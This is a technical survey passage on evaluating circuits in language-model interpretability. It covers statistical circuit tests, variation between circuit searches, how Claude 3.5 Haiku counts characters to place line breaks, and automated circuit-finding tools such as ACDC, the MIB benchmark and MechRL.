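Even with a fixed ablation, a score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. They expected an ideal circuit to perform as well as the model, to contain everything the model needs for the task, and to have no redundant edges. Each expectation became a strict test:

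- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit may win on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores on the same prompts. To test this, they compared the observed relationship with what random pairings of the scores would produce.
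- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test finds that its effect does not exceed at least 90% of these reference effects.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly higher than the model on 75% of prompts fails, although its average score may be almost perfect. A circuit without the heads that lower the right answer's score could easily fail this way.

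Shi and colleagues tested two compiled circuits, which behaved as expected, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Edges removable at little cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | A few |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | About 20% |
| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail | About 50% |

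The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from small models. The indirect object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test, but that test concerned whole heads, and a head can be necessary even if many of its listed connections are not.

A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real defect, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

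A much easier test compares each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges. None of the four is an arbitrary collection of edges, even though all four fail at least one strict test.

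In another comparison, ablating the published circuit for the indirect object and greater-than tasks did more damage than ablating the entire model, but only when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. One likely reason is that replacing everything reproduces the model's normal behaviour on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, which can favour the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

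### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

If many edges are removable, two searches could return different circuits even when the model's computation is the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model has to predict the target.

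The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and ran the ACDC search program three times for each, on fresh prompts. This produced 75 circuits. They compared pairs of circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either.

In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band. In the smallest, the averages were 0.763 and 0.795. The difference between bands was statistically reliable in all five models but small compared with the variation between repeated searches.

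Bayat Makou and colleagues then examined whether the differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with a core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges that set one band's circuit apart, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band the edges came from

The added edges don't seem to handle rare words in a special way, since they would then help much less with common words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the strict core and a full circuit.

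Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but work equally well on other prompts. They attribute it to redundancy. ACDC removes one edge at a time, so if two routes carry the same information, it can remove either with little effect, but then the other is needed. Small differences in the prompts can decide which route it keeps. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet circuits from one search worked almost equally well on the prompts from another search.

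A negative result like this needs evidence that the method could have found a real difference. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model has to copy from the prompt or give an answer it memorised in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer efficiency was about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

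In a second task, the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject. Transfer efficiencies on this task were 94% to 99% across three bands with words of matching length. In the copying task, circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this an artefact because it disappeared under zero ablation. That evidence is weak for the larger models, since zero ablation reduced their accuracy to almost nothing and left little room for an advantage to appear.

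They also tested nodes instead of edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The indirect object circuit showed the opposite pattern, with a higher score when edges were tested. The strict core lacks many edges that copying needs, and node-level testing restores them. The indirect object score can exceed 100% if the missing connections work against the right answer. Testing nodes can thus make a circuit look better or worse than testing only the edges that define it.

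### Noise from the search method

Some of the variation between repeated searches comes from how a program estimates each edge's importance. Wu and colleagues studied EAP-IG, a widely used method that moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step, it calculates a gradient, which shows how strongly the output metric responds to the edge's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that particular step:

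- EAP-IG: (*a*_K − *a*₀) · average of *g*ₖ
- CEAP: Σₖ *g*ₖ · (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

Here *a*ₖ is the activation at step *k*, *g*ₖ is the gradient there, and *K* is the number of steps. Suppose there are two steps, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first and stays at 1 in the second. The gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the edge contributes 2 to the output. CEAP gives 2, but EAP-IG gives 1 because it assigns half of the activation's change to the second step, where the gradient is 0.

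For three tasks and four models, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each sample. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. A better estimate therefore reduces the noise, but it did not remove the differences between templates.

### Different wording, different circuits

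Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. When GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. They also found that circuits varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the indirect object and greater-than tasks.

They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Someone who edits a known circuit to change a model's behaviour could not be sure how the model would respond to unfamiliar wording. In one example, they patched a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

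Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that needs no corrupted prompts. For each important attention pattern, the method looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make the attention fall below a threshold. It then traces those signals back through the model. The researchers used 3,000 indirect object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

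The study found no single circuit in any of its three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped mainly by whether the subject or the indirect object came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed only weak grouping of either kind.

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 did the same job in both name orders but received very different signals. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 used this mark to find the name. When the indirect object came first, the signals marked its position in a more general way. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed the researchers' statistical test, so the difference between the signals is better established than its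 interpretation. This difference could help explain why Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness for one name order, but neither study tested the connection.

The groups are also looser than the phrase "prompt-specific circuits" suggests, because most of the variation was between prompts of the same type. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two prompts with the same name order were on average only 2% to 4% closer than those for two prompts chosen from the full set. For prompts with the same wording, the figure was 1% to 15% in GPT-2 small, 8% to 22% in Pythia-160M and 1% to 6% in Gemma-2 2B.

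Franco and colleagues also compared circuits in very fine units, recording both which components were connected and which direction in the residual stream each connection used. This allows 658,944 possible units in GPT-2 small. When they compared only heads and MLPs, circuits from different templates looked more alike. Granularity thus affects how many circuits a task appears to have, as well as how faithful each one is.

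### One circuit or many

The three 2026 studies agree that searches on one task can return very different sets of edges, but they interpret this differently. Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues take differences between templates as evidence that the model solves the task in several ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different edges are not enough evidence for this, and that researchers must first test whether a circuit from one condition fails in another. They consider the result for head 9.9 similar to their own, since the head keeps its role while its inputs change.

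The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Changing word frequency is unlikely to require a new copying rule. Changing name order moves the answer, so a model may well need different information to find it. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position as well as a name. A model might therefore use the same broad algorithm for both name orders, finding the repeated name and avoiding it, but encode the position differently. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the explanation has to be.

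A transfer test across templates would narrow the disagreement. Researchers could take a circuit from prompts that name the subject first, keep only its edges, and measure its accuracy on prompts that name the indirect object first. If the test kept each edge at all token positions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, it could still miss differences between the circuits. An edge that works at one position in one template and at a different position in the other would appear to transfer, even if the two circuits used it differently.

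Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, instead of relying on human judgement. This definition needs a rule for when two circuits are the same. Three searches on the same kind of copying prompt could count as three tasks under a strict rule based on shared edges, while a rule based on transfer would treat them as one.

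## Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads in small or openly available models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, determines where to start a new line in fixed-width text. It divides the model into much finer parts than attention heads.

### A task that requires counting

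Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only tokens, which do not come with a character count. The line width isn't given either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

Suppose each line can have at most 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

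The main measure of the phenomenon is the probability the model gives to a newline, which is 0.79 in the aluminum example. To test the behaviour more widely, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

This measure depends on both counting characters and predicting the next word. A model that counted perfectly would still break the line in the wrong place if it predicted too short a word.

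### Learned features and the replacement model

The team first tried activation patching and probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from another model's activations. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They did not yet know that they had to distinguish the line width from the current character count, or that the model represents the width only at newline tokens. They trained some probes on a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly.

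They then turned to learned features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the model's activations as a combination of more specific features. Only a few of the millions of features are active on any one token.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a second network called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's MLP layers:

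- Feature activations: *a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*ₑ(*l*) · *x*(*l*))
- Imitated MLP output: *ŷ*(*l*) = Σₘ *W*_d(*m* → *l*) · *a*(*m*), for *m* from 1 to *l*

Here *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, *W*ₑ and *W*_d are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. Training reduces the difference between *ŷ*(*l*) and the real MLP output and penalizes the use of many features.

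Replacing the MLPs with these imitations and leaving the attention heads unchanged gives a replacement model. For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model, which adds the imitations' errors back in and holds the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

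An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output. The nodes are input tokens, active features, possible outputs and errors. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them, and the edges entering a feature add up to its input. If a feature receives 1.2 from one feature, 0.4 from another and 0.4 from an error node, the graph accounts for 80% of its input, and the rest comes from something the transcoder did not capture. Because a full graph can have millions of edges, researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

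### How good the imitation is

A circuit drawn in this way describes the replacement model, which is a proxy for the model that researchers want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues checked the proxy in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's (small 18-layer model) | 50% of prompts |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 21.7% |
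| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original | 0.72 |
| Similarity between the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and the original, one layer later | About 0.8 (cosine) |

The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The last two checks matter most for a circuit because they compare what happens after an intervention. Their results support short steps in a graph better than long chains, since the discrepancies grow considerably over further layers.

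Newer transcoders still leave much unexplained. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) has a replacement score of 0.617, meaning that features account for about 62% of the influence on the output and error nodes for the rest. Errors can also be concentrated in the part of the prompt that most needs explaining. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

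A good reconstruction score does not guarantee a good replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders ranked between two other methods in how accurately they reconstructed MLP outputs. But the complete replacement model built from transcoders made predictions that differed substantially more from the original model's than did those of any version built from the original model's own neurons.

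The transcoder can also produce the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, and the usual penalty on active features favored this replacement. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

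### A replication on a known mechanism

Researchers can test circuit tracing by applying it to a behavior they can already explain. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that make years before the start date less likely and later years more likely.

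Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own cross-layer transcoder, which had 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers drew an attribution graph for this one prompt, selected the most influential features, and then varied the start year to see which end years each feature promoted.

Several features promoted larger numbers, as expected, but they matched the known neurons only loosely. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted end years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the start year was 1711. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers and so worked against the task. A fourth promoted even end years after odd start years.

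The replication shows that the method can find relevant parts without the laborious experiments of the original study. It is weaker evidence that the method recovers the mechanism, because Goodfire compared each feature's direct contribution to the logits and did not test the features by intervention. Choosing features from a single prompt may also explain why some are so narrow, and the researchers suggest averaging over many prompts.

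### From the graph to an algorithm

For the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues took their features from a related kind of network, a crosscoder with 10 million features, so the error rates of the transcoders do not carry over directly. The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt suggested four steps:

1. Count the characters in the current line.
2. Work out the line width from earlier lines.
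3. Compare the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. Check whether the next word fits, and predict a newline if it does not.

The graph alone could not explain the third step, because attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. They show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of induction, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

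The team therefore used another technique to identify which pairs of features make a head attend to a token. For one head, the most important pair was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" and "the current character count is 35–50". This led them to the heads that compare the current character count with the length of the previous line.

Labelling the features was also difficult. Dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the differences became clear only when the team measured each feature's activation at every character count in the wrapped text.

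### Counting on a curve

Ten features represent the character count. Each responds to a range of counts. The ranges overlap, and they grow wider further along the line. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65.

The features turned out to be points along a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 resulting vectors, which formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix, within those dimensions.

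A probe that fits the count to a straight line would have been misleading here, because it predicts the count almost perfectly after layer 1 (*R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect) even though the count lies along a curve. A curve can wind around while still rising steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does. The high score shows that the model has the information, but it doesn't show the shape of the representation, which the later steps depend on.

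The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct in only six dimensions, without long vectors. On a straight line, neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 would either be too close to tell apart or require very long vectors for high counts. Giving each count an independent direction would take 150 dimensions. Even so, probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

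Several attention heads produce the character count together. In the first layer, a head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its attention pattern therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains, and tokens average about four characters. A head that switches after four tokens would contribute an estimate of about 16 characters while it still attends to the newline. It then adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. This part of the analysis omits the MLPs because attention heads affected the count four times as much.

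### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Attention heads that the team calls "boundary heads" compare the character count with the line width through their QK weights, which rotate one curve relative to the other so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. These heads then attend strongly to the earlier newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

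Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this from the weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. The boundary head's QK weights raised that peak to almost 1 and shifted the best match for each count to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

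A straight line would not allow this comparison, because the product of a count and a width keeps growing as either one grows and does not peak where the two nearly match.

One boundary head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes all the relevant distances. After finding the first of these heads, the team correctly predicted others.

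Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost independent directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a random position that needs a newline above a random one that does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model must also do something more complex for words of several tokens. They did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it adapts when the width changes within a document.

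### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses these representations, the team first set the dimensions that hold the character count to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. For comparison, they used a random set of dimensions of the same size. Removing the two dimensions that represent the remaining characters also mainly affected newline predictions.

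The second intervention changed the count instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count *c*:

new activation = old activation − *μ*(42) + *μ*(*c*)

Replacing only the six dimensions of the count curve, in three early layers and for the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline. A similar replacement for the number of remaining characters also changed the prediction.

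The second test is more informative because changing the count should move the line break in a predictable direction. But it does not completely isolate the character count, since lines with more characters usually have more tokens too, and the average activation for a given character count may also reflect the token count.

These experiments test individual steps, not the faithfulness of the four-step account as a whole.

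### Inputs designed to disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to design inputs that should make the mechanism fail. Some counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in files that record changes to code, they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section. Putting "@@" in ordinary prose might therefore make these heads start counting from the wrong place.

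The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the "@@" as expected, and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. The insertion also caused errors when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

To test whether any strange insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs reduced the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code or used as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to reduce the newline's probability more.

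This is stronger evidence than a successful prediction on ordinary text, since few other explanations would predict an effect specific to "@@". The correlation across the other pairs is less conclusive, because code symbols could also affect the prediction by making the model expect code. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the symbols in place would help separate the two effects.

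### Line breaks and counting in other models

Researchers have since found similar curves in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeats the wrapped-text experiments on several model families and finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts newlines.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a helix for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating its three dimensions made line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained one copy of the model on correct line breaks and another only to make its internal helix more regular, with no feedback on its output. They measured how far each model's line breaks were from the right place:

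| Model | Average error, in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error, which supports the idea that the helix matters for the task. But the model with the most regular helix did not make the fewest errors, so the fit to a helix is a poor guide to performance. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Most of the improvement therefore depended on other changes from training.

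The comparison mechanism may also serve other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same geometric pattern in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when the model writes a sentence of a set length, and identified other tasks that use the pattern.

Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in three open models on four tasks: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. When the model had to combine information from different positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

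## Circuits found by search programs and AI agents

Testing every connection in GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of patching experiments, too many to run by hand. A search program can run them all and keep the connections that score well on its metric. A person who patches by hand also looks at attention patterns and may notice an odd result, as Wang and colleagues did when removing the name movers barely changed the model's performance. The program selects connections by score alone, so a flaw in the metric leads to errors in the circuit.

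### ACDC, edge by edge

ACDC, the search program from Conmy and colleagues, needs four things from the researcher: a graph of the model's components, a set of prompts with corrupted counterparts, a metric and a threshold. The default metric is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and order the components from the output back to the input.
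2. Take one edge that enters the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Delete the edge for good if *D*(without the edge) − *D*(with the edge) < *τ*. Otherwise restore it.
4. After trying every edge into this component, move on to the next one.

Here *D* is the circuit's average divergence from the full model, and *τ* is the threshold. Suppose *τ* is 0.02 and *D* is 0.10. The search removes an edge if doing so raises *D* to only 0.11, but then keeps the next edge if removing it would raise *D* to 0.16. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each add 0.01 would raise *D* by 1.

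Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This is a good result for the search, but the published circuit is an imperfect benchmark. Shi and colleagues later found that about half of its edges could be removed with little effect.

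ACDC returns a list of edges, not an algorithm. People still have to choose the phenomenon, set up the search, and work out what each remaining component does. The five component types had names only because earlier researchers had interpreted them.

### When the search exceeds the model

The choice of metric affected ACDC's results considerably. Conmy and colleagues measured how well it separated edges in the published circuits from other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly chance:

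| Task | Optimising KL divergence | Optimising the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 |

They attribute the drop to over-optimisation. A program that maximises the logit difference will remove any component that lowers it, and can end up with a circuit whose logit difference is larger than the model's. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the value to match was about 3.55. KL divergence avoids this because it penalises any departure from the model's predictions. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

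Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on networks whose trained weights they had reset, which should contain no circuit for the task. Two rival methods could still improve their scores on the reset networks under some settings, so they can evidently find circuits that don't exist. All methods did much better on the trained networks.

### A common benchmark

Later search methods were each tested differently, which made them hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set fixed tasks, prompts and metrics for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Two of the tasks, indirect object identification and two-digit arithmetic, were already well studied. The other two, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and school science questions, were new to circuit research. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

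Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" had covered two different goals, and they gave each its own metric:

- CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*
- CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

*C*ₖ is the circuit a method finds when allowed to keep at most a share *k* of the edges, and *f* is the circuit's faithfulness, which is 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one. The benchmark estimates both integrals from ten circuit sizes. CPR is higher for circuits that promote the right answer, and CMD is lower for circuits that match the model. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, an excellent score, but CMD would be 0.5, a poor one.

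The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to carry out a known circuit for the indirect object task. For this model they could check the edges directly, on the same kind of scale from chance to perfect. A selection of the results:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, indirect object, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
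| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on, calculates the gradients only once. The version of EAP-IG that steps between inputs had the best average across tasks and both metrics, but several others did nearly as well.

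Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the poor ranking. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, so it can miss joint effects. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a method that is faithful in one model may not find the right edges in another.

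In a shared task on the benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the submissions generally matched or beat earlier methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between data samples. The averaged scores reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, which means the circuits favoured the right answer far more than the model does. None of the new methods has a score on the known circuit, so the reported gains are in faithfulness only.

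### Searching for sets of components

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot and add two measures of what happens when the circuit is missing. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component. "Net" subtracts the harm to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

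If patching a circuit does 90% of the possible damage to its own task, and 40% and 20% to two others, its net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, where 0.3 is the average damage to the other two tasks. A circuit full of general-purpose components would score poorly even if it were perfectly faithful.

Their search method, JuntaLearner, also addresses the problem of backup heads. In GPT-2 small, patching the name movers together had an effect of 0.14 on the logit difference, compared with 0.74 for patching their backups. A search that relied on these numbers would rank the backups first. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held some later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

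JuntaLearner draws sets of heads and patches all the heads in a set together. It makes heads from high-scoring sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets. Unlike Gong and colleagues' method, it doesn't require identifying the primary heads in advance. On five tasks in three models, it did better than the gradient-based methods on both the kill and net metrics, and at least as well as exact patching of single heads.

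CircuitKIT (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*) combines many of the established methods in one package. It includes 13 search algorithms and can turn a user's own dataset into pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. It reports six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score, because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Its developers have tested six of the algorithms on several model families, but have validated the other seven only on the indirect object task in GPT-2.

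### MechRL and its three checks

ACDC starts from nothing for every new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead trained one agent to prune circuits by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. The agent practised on 12 behaviours in GPT-2 small, four versions each of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge that leaves one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

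Φ = *w*(1 − *k*/*K*) − *λ* · max(0, *t* − *f*)

where *k* is the number of edges left out of *K* = 3,000 candidates, *f* is faithfulness, *t* is the target for it, and *w* and *λ* are weights. Because *λ* is large, the agent gains by cutting edges until faithfulness would fall below the target.

This reward does not depend on which parts the intact model uses. If the agent cuts the name movers and keeps their backups, the backups supply the answer. The circuit is then small and faithful and gets a high reward, but it leaves out the heads that write most of the answer in the intact model.

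Khadka therefore checked the circuits in three ways, using seven behaviours that the agent had not practised on:

- **Recovery of known parts.** For six of the behaviours, earlier studies had named the components responsible. The circuits contained 42 of these 44 components.
- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit from the full model brought faithfulness down to between −0.05 and 0.04, about the level of a model with every edge cut. This check could expose the backup circuit in the example, because the name movers would still work.
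- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00.

The necessity result is the most informative. The circuits in these checks had 480 to 1,175 edges in a graph of only 158 nodes, so they could include most known components without being very selective, and the recovery check does not penalise extra components. Random edges are also a weak baseline, since they rarely form a working route from input to output. Khadka's specificity check differs from the net measure because it doesn't test whether the circuit matters equally for other tasks.

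ACDC found smaller circuits than the agent on nine of ten behaviours. Its circuit for predicting a pronoun had 67 edges, while the agent's had 390 after some extra training on that task. The trained agent needed about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, and ACDC needed between 3,400 and 20,000. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training took another 40,000 per behaviour. Khadka claims that an agent can learn a way of pruning that carries over to new behaviours, but not that it needs fewer runs overall.

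The agent also depends on EAP-IG, which selects the 3,000 candidate edges. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidates.

### Language models that explain circuits

All of these programs leave the interpretation to people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave that step to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. They told the agent which components made up each of six published circuits, including two for the indirect object task. The agent studied one component at a time. It proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, read the results and revised its hypotheses, averaging 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

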